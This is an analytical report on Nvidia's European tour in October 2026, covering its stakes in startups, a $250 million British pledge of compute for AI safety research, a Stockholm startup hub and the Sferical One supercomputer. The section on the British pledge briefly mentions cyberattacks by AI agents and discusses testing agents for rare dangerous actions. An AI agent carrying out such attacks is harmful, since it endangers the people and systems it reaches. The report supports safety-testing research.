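A material's behaviour depends on which atoms it contains and how they fit together. Chemists can predict much of it with density functional theory, a method that calculates how electrons are distributed around the atoms and the energy of the arrangement. The method is slow because, in its standard form, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a sample twice as large takes about eight times as long. Surfaces take especially long. In a perfect crystal the same few atoms repeat in every direction, but a surface interrupts the pattern, so the calculation has to include several layers of atoms plus whatever is on top.

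AI offers a shortcut. Researchers train a neural network on many completed calculations until it can estimate the energy of a new arrangement directly from the positions of the atoms. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

force = −(change in energy ÷ change in position)

A program can then move the atoms along these forces until they settle. This is far faster than the full calculation, so researchers can screen many more candidates. AFP reports that Entalpic uses generative AI, which suggests that its models generate new materials as well as scoring chemists' lists. Researchers still need to check these materials, normally with the full calculation and then in a laboratory, because a material that looks good on a computer may be impossible to make.

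For a surface, an important quantity is how strongly a molecule sticks to it:

binding energy = energy of surface and molecule together − energy of surface alone − energy of molecule alone

Suppose the three energies are −511.2, −500 and −10 electronvolts. The binding energy is then −1.2 electronvolts, and the molecule sticks because this is negative. An error of 0.2% in the first number, about 1 electronvolt, would nearly cancel the binding energy unless similar errors in the other two offset it. A model can therefore predict total energies very accurately and still be useless for choosing a surface.

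The chemical industry, which AFP names as Entalpic's field, needs such calculations for catalysts, materials that speed up a reaction. A good catalyst holds molecules firmly enough for them to react but loosely enough to release the product. Chipmakers have a related problem when they build up some layers by letting a gas react with the surface of a silicon wafer, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. They may want the gas to stick to one material but not to its neighbour. A badly chosen pair of materials can also leak current or increase resistance where the finished layers meet.

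Entalpic is thus the only one of the four that could supply the chip industry. Nvidia pays other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture its chips, so Entalpic's customers would be those manufacturers or the businesses that sell them chemicals and equipment. A new material usually takes years to reach a production line. Entalpic should need GPUs sooner, though the neural networks used to model atoms are generally much smaller than large language models, and most of the computing may go into screening candidate materials.

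## The stakes in British, German and other startups

At an evening event in London on 14 October, Huang named five companies in which Nvidia planned to buy shares: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) reported the plans the next morning. Nvidia added four German startups at the Berlin investment summit the following week. Nvidia gave no price or percentage for any of the nine, so the best evidence about these deals is the companies' work and previous fundraising.

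### Boltz and Prima Mente

Boltz builds AI models for drug discovery. Most drugs work by sticking to a protein, a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. A drug that fits into a pocket on the protein's surface can block the protein or change what it does. Chemists can find the shape of the drug and protein together by experiment, for example by crystallising the pair and firing X-rays at the crystal, but this can take months. A structure-prediction model starts from the sequence of the protein's chain and the drug's chemical formula. It places the atoms at random, then moves them in many small steps towards an arrangement like those in its training data.

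Chemists also need to know how tightly the pair holds together. They measure this with the dissociation constant, K, which is the drug concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. At any other concentration:

share of protein occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + K)

A drug with a K of 10 nanomolar (a unit of concentration) occupies 90% of the protein when it reaches 90 nanomolar in the patient's tissue. A similar molecule with a K of 100 nanomolar occupies only 47% at the same concentration. Their binding energies differ by about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than 2% of the energy of an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms. A model can therefore predict the shape correctly and still rank the candidates badly.

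Boltz's founders built three open-source models. Boltz-1 predicts molecular shapes, Boltz-2 also estimates binding strength, and BoltzGen designs new molecules to bind to a chosen target. Because anyone can download these models, the company needs something else to sell. Butcher reports that in January 2026 Boltz launched a platform called Boltz Lab, began a collaboration with the drug company Pfizer, and announced its seed round, co-led by the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz, Amplify Partners and Zetta Venture Partners. More GPUs make it faster to screen candidate molecules. If one GPU needed 20 seconds per candidate, it would take 231 days to screen a million, whereas 100 GPUs would take less than two and a half days.

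According to NVIDIA, Prima Mente wants to find biomarkers, subtypes and drug targets for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease, such as a molecule in the blood. Subtypes matter because patients with the same diagnosis may be ill for different reasons. If a drug helps only one of three equally common subtypes, its average benefit in a trial that mixes all the patients is a third of what it would be in a trial of that subtype alone. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit rises with the inverse square of its size, so the mixed trial needs about nine times as many.

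Prima Mente trains a foundation model on large amounts of biological data and looks for patterns that distinguish patients from healthy people, or some patients from others. Its next model, Pleiades 2, combines five kinds of data. The company is developing it using time allocated on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Prima Mente was already using Nvidia's hardware, which Nvidia says made training nearly three times as fast. If the model finds a pattern, researchers still have to confirm it in new patients.

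### Riverlane

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For some problems, such as simulating molecules, a machine with enough reliable qubits could be far faster than any ordinary computer. But qubits are fragile. If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time. With 10,000 operations, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Many useful calculations need millions or billions of operations.

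Ordinary computers can protect data by keeping spare copies. The laws of quantum mechanics forbid copying an unknown qubit, and reading a qubit destroys the combination it holds. Error correction gets round this by spreading one qubit's information over several and checking only whether they agree with each other. In the simplest version there are three qubits and two checks:

- If qubits 1 and 2 agree, and 2 and 3 agree, there is no error to fix.
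- If only the check on 1 and 2 fails, qubit 1 has flipped.
- If only the check on 2 and 3 fails, qubit 3 has flipped.
- If both checks fail, qubit 2 has flipped.

The scheme breaks down if two or more qubits flip at once. With a flip probability of p for each qubit, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which for p = 0.001 is about three in a million. Three mediocre qubits thus do the work of one that is over 300 times more reliable. Real codes need many more qubits, often hundreds for each protected one, because there is a second kind of quantum error to correct and the checks themselves can go wrong.

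An ordinary processor called a decoder has to work out from the checks which errors occurred. In some designs, a new round of checks arrives about every microsecond. If a decoder takes two microseconds per round, after one second it has a backlog that would take another second to clear. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes Riverlane as combining hardware and software for error correction. Decoders also need recalibration because the error rates of individual qubits drift. Butcher notes that Riverlane has shown GPUs can speed this up.

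A large quantum computer will need a lot of ordinary computing beside it, which gives Nvidia a reason to welcome quantum computing even though quantum computers might one day take some work away from GPUs. Of the British companies for which Butcher gives figures, Riverlane has raised the most, with $125 million by August 2024. Its backers include the British government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

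### Hiverge and Foresight

Hiverge, founded in Cambridge by former Google DeepMind researchers, is building an AI tool that improves algorithms. Such tools usually work in a loop. A language model writes variations on a program, a computer runs them and scores each for correctness and speed, and the model writes new variations on the best ones. The method suits problems where a computer can check the answer and is much less useful where a person has to judge.

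Matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI, is a good example of how a better algorithm can reduce computation. Multiplying two 2-by-2 grids of numbers usually takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Larger grids can be split into quarters repeatedly, and the saving compounds with each split. Grids of 1,024 by 1,024 can be split ten times, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 74%, since (7/8)¹⁰ is about 0.26. The practical gain is smaller because the method needs extra additions and moves more data.

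Nvidia may gain from better algorithms even though they can reduce the number of GPUs a customer needs for a given job, because cheaper training could lead developers to train more models. Nvidia could also use Hiverge's tool on its own software. Hiverge had raised only $5 million when it launched, from investors including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, so even a small investment from Nvidia would change its finances.

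Of the five startups, Foresight has the most direct connection to Nvidia's sales, although it has little to do with building AI. It sells software that predicts delays in construction projects, especially data centres. Delays are common on such projects because many things have to go right. If a site needs transformers, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and each has an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is 51%. With ten such items, it is 11%. Software that identifies the item most likely to be late gives the builder time to reschedule the work or find another supplier.

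Foresight's customers include Google and Compass Datacenters, and the company claims that one in five data-centre owners use its platform. Butcher notes sarcastically that a customer whose building is late has nowhere to put its GPUs. Foresight raised $25 million in March 2026 in a round led by Macquarie Capital's venture arm.

### The four German companies

The four German startups work in very different fields, according to Wallstreetcn: robots, hospital software, video and audio generation, and satellites.

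Agile Robots, a spin-off from the German Aerospace Center, makes robots for manufacturing, logistics and healthcare. Of these startups, it best fits the physical AI that Huang promoted in Berlin. The company says its robots can learn a new task in hours, compared with weeks to reprogram a traditional industrial robot. This presumably applies to tasks close to those in the training data. Agile Robots adapts a pre-trained foundation model to the customer's workplace. Like Genesis AI, it has to collect its own data on physical movement, so it records robots in its own factories and combines the recordings with simulated data and data from people.

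Agile Robots is also an early and important customer of what it calls Europe's first industrial AI cloud. This is probably the hub that Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom announced in November 2025. If so, Agile Robots was indirectly renting Nvidia's GPUs before October 2026.

Avelios Medical develops hospital management software with AI features. Tracking patients, beds, test results and bills is mostly ordinary database work, but a language model can draft discharge letters or pick out the relevant parts of a long record. Avelios therefore probably uses GPUs regularly, as Doctolib does, but on a much smaller scale, since it sells to hospitals and does not have tens of millions of patients using its product directly.

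Mirelo develops models that generate video and audio, which takes a lot of compute because the output is large. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames a second contains about 1.5 billion numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. The same length of stereo sound, at 48,000 measurements a second per channel, contains fewer than a million. Developers compress both before training, but a video model still has to keep objects and lighting consistent from one frame to the next, and any sound has to match the picture. Mirelo will probably use a lot of GPUs for a company of its size.

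Reflex Aerospace, which designs and builds satellites, is a less obvious customer for AI chips. The most likely connection is computing in orbit. A satellite in low orbit can send data to a given ground station for only about ten minutes per pass. If it collects a terabyte of images in a day and transmits a gigabit per second, it needs more than 13 passes to send them all. A processor on board could discard cloudy images or send only data on the ships it detects. Reflex would then need small, efficient chips, though Stanciuc reports only that Nvidia announced an intention to invest.

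### Huang's list of fourteen

Of the 14 startups that Huang counted in his Berlin speech, 13 have names:

- France: Doctolib, Entalpic, Genesis AI and Pigment
- Britain: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane
- Germany: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace

The fourteenth stake remains unidentified. It could be in a Swedish company, but the main event of the Stockholm stop was the launch of a supercomputer, Sferical One. Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026) lists its owners as AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments, so the stake is not in the company that operates the machine.

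Ireland is another possibility. 钛媒体's *黄仁勋：英伟达已向欧洲科技生态投入近100亿美元*, an item on a Chinese technology news site, includes Dublin in Huang's list of cities on the tour. That may be a mistake, since the Chinese name for Dublin is the name for Berlin with one character in front. A third candidate is the unnamed French startup whose small two-legged robots, Microducks, performed on stage during the Berlin speech, according to trend.at. But a demonstration doesn't imply an investment, and Huang may also have miscounted.

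trend.at names two further German companies in which Nvidia holds shares: the robot maker Neura Robotics and Black Forest Labs, best known for models that generate images. Neither was among the four that Nvidia named at the summit, so both are probably older holdings. Avelios Medical and Mirelo look like new ones, while Agile Robots and Reflex Aerospace may be receiving a second investment.

### The pattern in Nvidia's choices

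The table covers the nine British and German companies and the two probable older holdings. The last column is an estimate based on each company's work.

| Field | Company | Country | Product | Nvidia's investment | Likely need for GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Boltz | Britain according to Nvidia, United States according to Butcher | Models of how molecules bind | October 2026 | High |
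| Biology | Prima Mente | Britain | Models of brain and nerve diseases | October 2026 | High |
| Healthcare software | Avelios Medical | Germany | Hospital management software | October 2026 | Modest |
| Quantum computing | Riverlane | Britain | Error correction | October 2026 | Modest now, perhaps high later |
| Algorithms | Hiverge | Britain | AI tool that improves programs | October 2026 | High |
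| Construction | Foresight | Britain | Forecasts of project delays | October 2026 | Low, but helps customers install GPUs |
| Robotics | Agile Robots | Germany | Robots for factories, logistics and healthcare | October 2026, possibly adding to an older stake | High |
| Robotics | Neura Robotics | Germany | Robots | Probably older | High |
| Video and audio generation | Mirelo | Germany | Generative models | October 2026 | High |
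| Image generation | Black Forest Labs | Germany | Generative models | Probably older | High |
| Space | Reflex Aerospace | Germany | Satellites | October 2026, possibly adding to an older stake | Low |

Five of the nine October companies probably need many GPUs for their size, for very different purposes. None of the nine mainly develops general-purpose language models. Nvidia already sells huge numbers of chips to the few companies that do, and they could cut their orders at the same time. Drug discovery, robotics and video would give Nvidia other sources of demand. These nine companies are too small to matter much to its revenue today, so the investments make more sense as a way to help whole fields grow around its technology.

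Butcher wrote on 15 October, before Nvidia had named the German companies, that the British and French startups all fit neatly into its strategy. This is true of Foresight and Riverlane, but almost any startup that does a lot of computing would fit the strategy of a company that sells computing hardware. Avelios and Reflex fit less well, which suggests that Nvidia also buys stakes for ordinary financial reasons. EconoTimes reported that on 20 October Huang described Nvidia as a major venture investor in Germany and told other investors to hurry, because Nvidia might reach promising companies before they did.

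Politics probably influenced the selection too. Nvidia announced four companies in France, five in Britain and four in Germany, and ranking Europe's startups on merit alone is unlikely to produce such an even split. The split gave Huang something to announce to each host. The German choices also suit a country that wants AI in its factories. On the day the summit opened, two German ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop models for physical AI.

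### Adding up the October deals

Nvidia has not published the amount of any of the 13 identified stakes, so the October deals cannot be shown to add up to $2 billion. One can still estimate whether they could plausibly reach that sum.

Earlier investors had put a total of about $200 million into Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge. Nvidia is taking minority stakes, so it will probably spend less than that on the four companies.

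If Huang's total of nearly $1 billion for Germany includes the four new stakes there, they cost less than $1 billion together. At least $800 million would then have to come from Prima Mente, the four French companies and the unidentified fourteenth. Doctolib could account for a good part of that, since 10% of the company at its April valuation would cost €360 million, or about $410 million. So the stakes could reach $2 billion, but only if nearly all of them are at the high end of what seems plausible. However, Huang used the past tense for the German total while Nvidia was still planning the four new deals, so the total may exclude them, in which case it doesn't limit how much they could cost.

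It is perhaps more likely that the $2 billion includes other support. The computing promised to British researchers would alone make up an eighth of the October pledge if Nvidia counted all five years of it.

The British stakes should be the easiest to check. Companies registered in Britain must report the number and price of new shares to Companies House, the public register, within a month of issuing them. If Nvidia buys new shares in Riverlane, Foresight, Hiverge or Prima Mente, the filings should show roughly how much money the company raised, though Nvidia's contribution may be harder to separate if others invest in the same round.

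## Support other than share purchases: British computing and the Stockholm hub

On 14 October Huang promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. It is the only British item of the tour with a published value. Nvidia is giving the computing away and gets no shares in return, so filings at Companies House will not help in checking it. In Stockholm the next day, Nvidia announced a hub for startups, where it will put some of its staff, and Huang joined the launch of a supercomputer, Sferical One. Swedish companies paid for the supercomputer, and Nvidia supplied the technology.

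### The British computing pledge

The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names three recipients: the Oxford-led BOLD lab; SOFAIR, a project under University College London; and Imperial College London. They will focus on foundation model security and robot safety. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Nvidia had not said how the labs would divide the computing. The News International says such institutions will receive "a key portion" of the support, so other researchers may get some of it.

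The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for security risks, may not receive any of the computing. The summary of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) says Nvidia is supporting the institute, but the article itself mentions only the institute's good reputation and says the computing will go to British experts. The institute could still benefit if university researchers develop tests it can use.

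According to trend.at, the researchers will test AI agents and work out ways to reduce the risks. Both jobs take a lot of compute. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages before it finishes a task, so one test run takes far more arithmetic than one answer from a chatbot. Rare failures also require many runs. If an agent does something dangerous with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

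1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Researchers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. If each run takes half an hour on one GPU, that is 15,000 GPU-hours, or $45,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. This covers one model doing one kind of task. Testing ten models on 20 kinds of task would cost $9 million, nearly a fifth of what Nvidia has promised for a year, and researchers would have to repeat many of the runs after trying a fix.

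A university would struggle to pay for this from an ordinary research grant, so the pledge could make new experiments possible if the labs find money elsewhere for staff to design the tests and interpret the results.

### What $50 million a year buys

The amount of computing behind the $250 million depends on how Nvidia priced an hour of GPU time, which reports of the pledge don't explain. Suppose a cloud company advertises a recent GPU at $5 an hour but charges $3 to customers who sign a long contract. Nvidia could honestly use either price to value the computing it provides. At the advertised price, $50 million pays for 10 million hours, enough to run about 1,140 GPUs all year. At the contract price, it pays for 16.7 million hours, enough for about 1,900 GPUs.

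The amount of computing researchers receive over five years also depends on whether Nvidia has promised a dollar value or a number of GPU hours. Suppose the price starts at $5 an hour and falls by 20% a year as newer chips arrive. If researchers get $50 million of computing every year at current prices, they receive about 82 million hours in total. If they get a fixed 10 million hours a year, they receive 50 million hours, worth $168 million at the prices of the time. Huang described the pledge as resources worth $50 million annually, which fits a dollar commitment better. If GPU prices rose, researchers would receive less computing under a dollar commitment than under a fixed number of hours.

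The first reports did not name the British cloud companies that will supply the computing. Nscale and CoreWeave are plausible guesses, because both were already working with Nvidia on AI factories in Britain. If Nvidia rents the capacity for cash, the cloud companies gain a steady customer for five years. Nvidia could instead give them chips in exchange for hours, which would cost it only what it paid to have the chips made, far less than their selling price. It also rents cloud capacity for its own engineers and could pass on hours they don't need. Either of these last two arrangements would cost Nvidia much less than $250 million.

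It is still unclear whether Nvidia counts any of this towards the October pledge of $2 billion, though EconoTimes listed the planned investments in the five British startups separately from it. If Huang promised to announce $2 billion of support within a week, Nvidia could include the full $250 million. If he promised to spend $2 billion by the end of the year, as AFP understood him, the computing would contribute little, because researchers would have received only about $11 million worth by 31 December even if they had started using it on 14 October.

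The remaining conditions matter more to the researchers than the accounting does. They need to know which GPUs they will get, when access begins, who chooses the projects and whether they can carry unused hours into the next year. They also need to know if they can publish results that embarrass Nvidia, which makes AI models and robotics software as well as chips. A lab that depends on Nvidia for next year's computing has some reason to avoid subjects that are awkward for the company. There is no sign that Nvidia has asked for any control over the research. Having an independent committee allocate the hours would remove most of the problem.

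Nvidia has commercial reasons to pay for safety research. Agents use a lot of computing power, and companies will run more agents if they trust them. Trust was low in October after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, which trend.at reports had kept the dangers of AI in public view for months. "AI capability and safety must advance together," Huang said when he announced the pledge, although in Stockholm the next day he said that the techniques for containing agents were already well known. Nvidia will also benefit in the longer term, because doctoral students who spend years writing software for its GPUs are likely to ask for the same GPUs when they move to a company, since rewriting the software for another make of chip takes time.

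### The Stockholm hub

Euronews' *Nvidia to open Stockholm AI hub for start-ups* (2026) reports that the hub will house selected Swedish startups and Nvidia staff in the same building, beside a biotechnology demonstration laboratory. The startups will work on health and climate problems. Nvidia's partner is the foundation of a co-founder of the Swedish payments company Klarna.

This is almost certainly Norrsken, which Klarna co-founder Niklas Adalberth set up in 2016 and which already runs shared offices for startups in Stockholm. The subject matter also fits, since Norrsken has an AI programme for founders who want to work on climate, health and food. The programme includes 24-hour competitions, called Fixathons, in which teams build software for a particular problem.

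The hub's opening date, selection rules and budget have yet to be established, as has Nvidia's share of the cost. The premises alone are unlikely to be worth much by Nvidia's standards. If the hub houses 40 startups with five people each, and a desk in central Stockholm rents for 5,000 kronor a month, the desks would be worth 12 million kronor a year, or about $1.2 million at ten kronor to the dollar. That is less than a thousandth of the October pledge. The laboratory could cost more than the desks, but that depends on what "demonstration" means. A laboratory where startups could run their own experiments would save them from buying expensive equipment, whereas a showroom where Nvidia and its partners present automated instruments to visitors would be much less useful to them.

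Nvidia's engineers' time is probably the most valuable thing it can offer in the building. Small companies often use GPUs badly, for example by leaving them idle while an ordinary processor prepares the next batch of data. An engineer who knows the hardware can often find this kind of problem in an afternoon. If fixing it makes a startup's training run 30% faster, the run needs 23% fewer GPU-hours. A startup that spends 2 million kronor a year on rented GPUs would then save about 460,000 kronor, perhaps more than it saves on office rent.

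In return, Nvidia gets to know young companies before most investors do. Its staff can see which teams are good and what they find difficult, which helps Nvidia choose future equity stakes and improve its software. Like the companies Nvidia buys shares in, these startups may also come to depend on that software, which would make it harder to change supplier if they later need 500 GPUs instead of five.

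### Gothenburg and Sweden's AI Factory

Nvidia was already a partner in another Swedish hub, AI Gothenburg. Invest in Gothenburg's *Sweden accelerates AI for entrepreneurs with NVIDIA as partner* describes the hub as a public-private project started by a group of entrepreneurs and due to open in 2026. The entrepreneurs are working with Business Region Göteborg, the regional business agency; Business Sweden, which promotes Swedish trade and investment; and large Swedish companies. Nvidia is the "technology partner", but it is unclear from that term whether it pays for anything.

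AI Gothenburg's main attraction is its contact with industry. Early-stage founders are supposed to develop, test and introduce their products together with established companies. This could help a startup that wants to predict machine breakdowns, for example, because it needs sensor recordings from machines that broke down, and a manufacturer has years of these. The manufacturer may also become the startup's first customer. The press release, published by Cision as *Sweden accelerates AI for entrepreneurs with NVIDIA as partner*, puts little emphasis on the hub's physical size, which makes sense if contact with companies matters more than office space.

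The Stockholm hub selects companies by the problems they work on. Many of their customers may be hospitals or public bodies, which tend to buy slowly. With Nvidia staff in the building, companies should get technical help more easily than at the Gothenburg hub, unless Nvidia places staff there too.

On the day Huang visited Stockholm, Nvidia also became a partner in an accelerator, a programme that helps young companies develop products and find customers. Evertiq's *Nvidia ska hjälpa svenska småföretag att utveckla AI* (2026) reports that Sweden's AI Factory will run it for startups and other small and medium-sized companies. The factory is one of the European Union's 19 AI factories, which are public supercomputers with advisers attached, and is not one of the Nvidia facilities of the same name. Two Swedish organisations lead it: the research institute RISE, and NAISS, which provides supercomputers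 to universities.

Nvidia will contribute expertise in GPU computing, AI software and developer tools, and the programme offers training and help reaching the market. The partners intend it for companies in fields such as life science, materials, autonomous systems and games. According to Evertiq, RISE had not disclosed how many companies would take part, when the programme would start or whether Nvidia would contribute anything besides expertise.

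European and Swedish taxpayers are paying for the computer itself. The budget for buying, installing and maintaining it is €29.76 million (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, pays half, and the Swedish Research Council the other half. Companies can use the AI Factory's computing for free.

An earlier project divided the work in much the same way. In June 2025, NAISS (2025) announced that it would work with Nvidia and the National Library of Sweden on Swedish language models. NAISS was to provide the computing to train and run them, and Nvidia the software and technical advice. Britain has the better deal in this respect because Nvidia is providing the computing there, which is normally the most expensive part. The Stockholm hub looks closer to the 2025 project, though Nvidia may add computing that the first reports did not mention.

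### Sferical One

Huang visited Stockholm on Thursday 15 October, as Dagens PS confirms, for the launch of a machine that had been running since late summer. Wallenberg Investments' *Swedish business consortium to build AI factory with NVIDIA* (2025) had announced the project in May 2025. Huang could therefore present something large in Sweden without Nvidia promising anything new.

Sferical One consists of 16 cabinets of the GB300 NVL72, a newer version of the GB200 NVL72. Each cabinet holds 72 GPUs, for a total of 1,152. Nordic Property News' *Swedish business consortium to build AI factory with Nvidia* described the original plan as two of Nvidia's standard supercomputer units, operated by a jointly owned company. One such unit normally contains eight cabinets, so the consortium seems to have built what it planned.

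Its owners are the drug company AstraZeneca, the telecoms company Ericsson, the defence company Saab, the bank SEB, and Wallenberg Investments. SKF, which makes bearings, is a "strategic partner". Wallenberg Investments manages the assets of foundations set up by the Wallenberg family, including part of the holding company Investor, which owns shares in the other four owners. These ties probably made it easier for the owners to agree on a shared machine. Jenny Nordlöw, who runs the operating company, Sferical AI, was an adviser to the family's office when she took the job, according to the trade site Datacenter Forum.

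Dagens PS puts the estimated cost at more than a billion kronor, or roughly $100 million. That is at least 62.5 million kronor per cabinet and 868,000 kronor, about $87,000, per GPU. These figures also cover the ordinary processors, memory and cooling equipment in each cabinet, and may include storage and installation. Nvidia's share of the money is not public but is probably large, because Nvidia designs most of what is in the cabinets.

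Owning such a machine makes financial sense only if it is busy. If Sferical One lasts five years and never stops, each GPU costs its owners about 20 kronor an hour, or $2, before electricity and staff. If it stands idle half the time, each useful hour costs $4. To match a rental price of $3 an hour, the owners would need to keep the GPUs busy about two-thirds of the time, and more once they have paid for electricity. Sharing helps because AstraZeneca can use the hours that SEB does not need. An equal division would give each of the four operating companies four cabinets, but one company could also borrow the whole machine for a week to train a large model.

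The owners have different plans for the computer. AstraZeneca wants to develop drugs better suited to individual patients, SEB hopes to improve its relations with customers, and Saab talks of predicting what will happen in certain scenarios. All three uses involve information that the companies would hesitate to put on a public cloud. Nordlöw told the Swedish news agency TT that the computer is in Sweden and the data does not leave the country, so the companies can use it for very sensitive material. The computer still relies on Nvidia's chips, however, so it may not make Sweden independent.

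Sferical One has 1,152 GPUs, less than a third of the number Mistral used to train its Large 4 model, so it is better suited to adapting existing models than to competing with the largest ones. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that researchers in Sweden and the other Nordic countries will be able to use the machine to adapt and run Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. The article is promotional and its photographs come from Nvidia, so its account of who will benefit warrants some caution. Dagens PS describes the computer as shared among its owners. Outside researchers may also get access, but neither account makes the terms clear.

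The business site Verdict reported in 2025 that the sale to the consortium would include access to Nvidia's AI experts and courses from its Deep Learning Institute. Nvidia said that year that it was setting up or expanding AI technology centres in six European countries, including Sweden, to train people and work with universities. Marcus Wallenberg, who chairs Wallenberg Investments, expected the project to help other Swedish companies too, through new skills and collaborations. It may, but sellers of expensive equipment also normally provide engineers to help customers use it.

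### The exchange in each case

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the recipients get | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| British computing pledge | Nvidia, at an unknown cost to itself | GPU time valued at $50 million a year for five years | Research that may make agents easier to sell, and researchers trained on its technology |
| Stockholm hub | To be established | Shared premises, contact with Nvidia staff and a demonstration laboratory | Early knowledge of startups that may become customers or investments |
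| AI Gothenburg | To be established | Contact with industrial companies and some technical support | Access to startups and to manufacturers that may buy AI systems |
| Accelerator at Sweden's AI Factory | The EU and Sweden for the computer; Nvidia for its experts' time | Training, advice and free computing | More companies that know how to use its software |
| Sferical One | AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, SEB and Wallenberg Investments | A supercomputer of their own, with expert help and training | Revenue, and large companies that build their AI work on its systems |

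Nvidia does not appear among Sferical One's owners, and none of the reports mentions Nvidia contributing to its price, so the machine doesn't belong in any total of Nvidia's European investments. Nvidia may spend some money on the two hubs and the accelerator, but probably too little to affect a total that Huang rounded to the nearest billion. Of the five arrangements, only the British pledge is large enough to affect the $2 billion figure.

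Sferical One provides a rough check on the British figure. At $5 per GPU per hour, $50 million a year would rent almost exactly as many GPUs as the Swedish machine contains. Nvidia would then be valuing five years' use of about one Sferical One at $250 million, while the Swedish companies bought theirs for roughly $100 million. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a rental price includes electricity, staff, a building and the cloud company's profit, while the Swedish owners pay their running costs separately. The British researchers may also get a different kind of GPU. Even so, if Nvidia based its figure on advertised rental prices, it could probably have bought and run an equivalent machine for considerably less than $250 million.

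## Huang's argument that Europe must join the AI race

In Paris on 13 October, Huang said that "Europe needs to get in the race". He gave his reasons piecemeal over the following nine days, in speeches, press conferences and a public conversation with Merz. Together with the explanations that other people offered around the tour, they make roughly this argument:

1. Europe is behind in AI.
2. A shortage of compute is one of the main causes.
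3. Europe's engineering industry gives it an advantage in physical AI.
4. Heavy regulation would stop a European AI industry before it got going.
5. Europe should therefore build now.

Huang's claim that Europe is behind is well supported, but his claim about regulation is the weakest, at least as he put it to Merz.

Huang has made similar arguments before about both Europe and the United States. *Nvidia chief calls AI 'the greatest equalizer'* (Adamson and Chan, 2025) reported his warning in Paris in June 2025 that Europe risked falling behind. A year later, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he argued that overreacting to AI's risks could weaken America's competitive edge. He is thus urging both the United States, which leads, and Europe, which lags, to go faster, and Nvidia sells chips to both. His premises could still be true, but they need checking against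 evidence that doesn't come from Nvidia.

### Europe's share of the world's AI computing

McHugh says Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 75%, but doesn't name a source for either figure. The American share matches one in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), who compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from public reports and estimated each machine's performance from the number and type of its chips. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China had 15%.

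McHugh's figures probably come from this dataset, and if so, they are less reliable than they look. Pilz and colleagues estimated that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The missing machines may be distributed differently across regions, since companies and governments vary in how much they disclose. Europe has many publicly funded supercomputers with published specifications, so the dataset may overstate Europe's share.

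The figures would also be 19 months old by the time of Huang's speech. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. If the world's total capacity grew as fast, it more than quadrupled between March 2025 and October 2026. Europe's share may have risen or fallen, but to double it at that rate of global growth, Europe would have had to expand its own capacity almost ninefold.

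Even a 10% share would be small for the size of Europe's economy, because the European Union alone produces about a sixth of the world's output. Europe also trails in models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL, noted that Europe has no company on the scale of Nvidia, Anthropic or OpenAI.

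### Is compute the cause?

"The big bottleneck is compute," Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of the AI investor General Catalyst, told reporters before Huang's Berlin speech. Nvidia's answer is its ready-made computing centre, which it says customers can install in as little as two weeks instead of six months.

Europeans can rent GPUs elsewhere, so having a small share of the world's GPUs doesn't by itself prevent them from training models. Sending 50 terabytes of training data across the Atlantic takes about 11 hours on a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a short time compared with a training run of several weeks. Local machines matter much more to a hospital or defence company that can't send its data abroad. Most other developers lack compute largely because they can't afford to rent it.

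Huang seems to agree in part. At a press conference in Berlin on 22 October, he urged Europe to strengthen its venture capital market, AFP reported in Noovo Info's *Dangers de l'IA* (2026). According to the *AI Index Report*, private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British ones. Mistral's €3 billion round, a European record, is about a ninth of what Nvidia put into OpenAI in a single investment.

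Europe may also have few GPUs partly because it has few large AI companies. Cloud companies build data centres where they expect customers, and the biggest customers are AI developers, most of which are American. If so, a government that bought GPUs without finding users for them would own expensive hardware that sat half idle.

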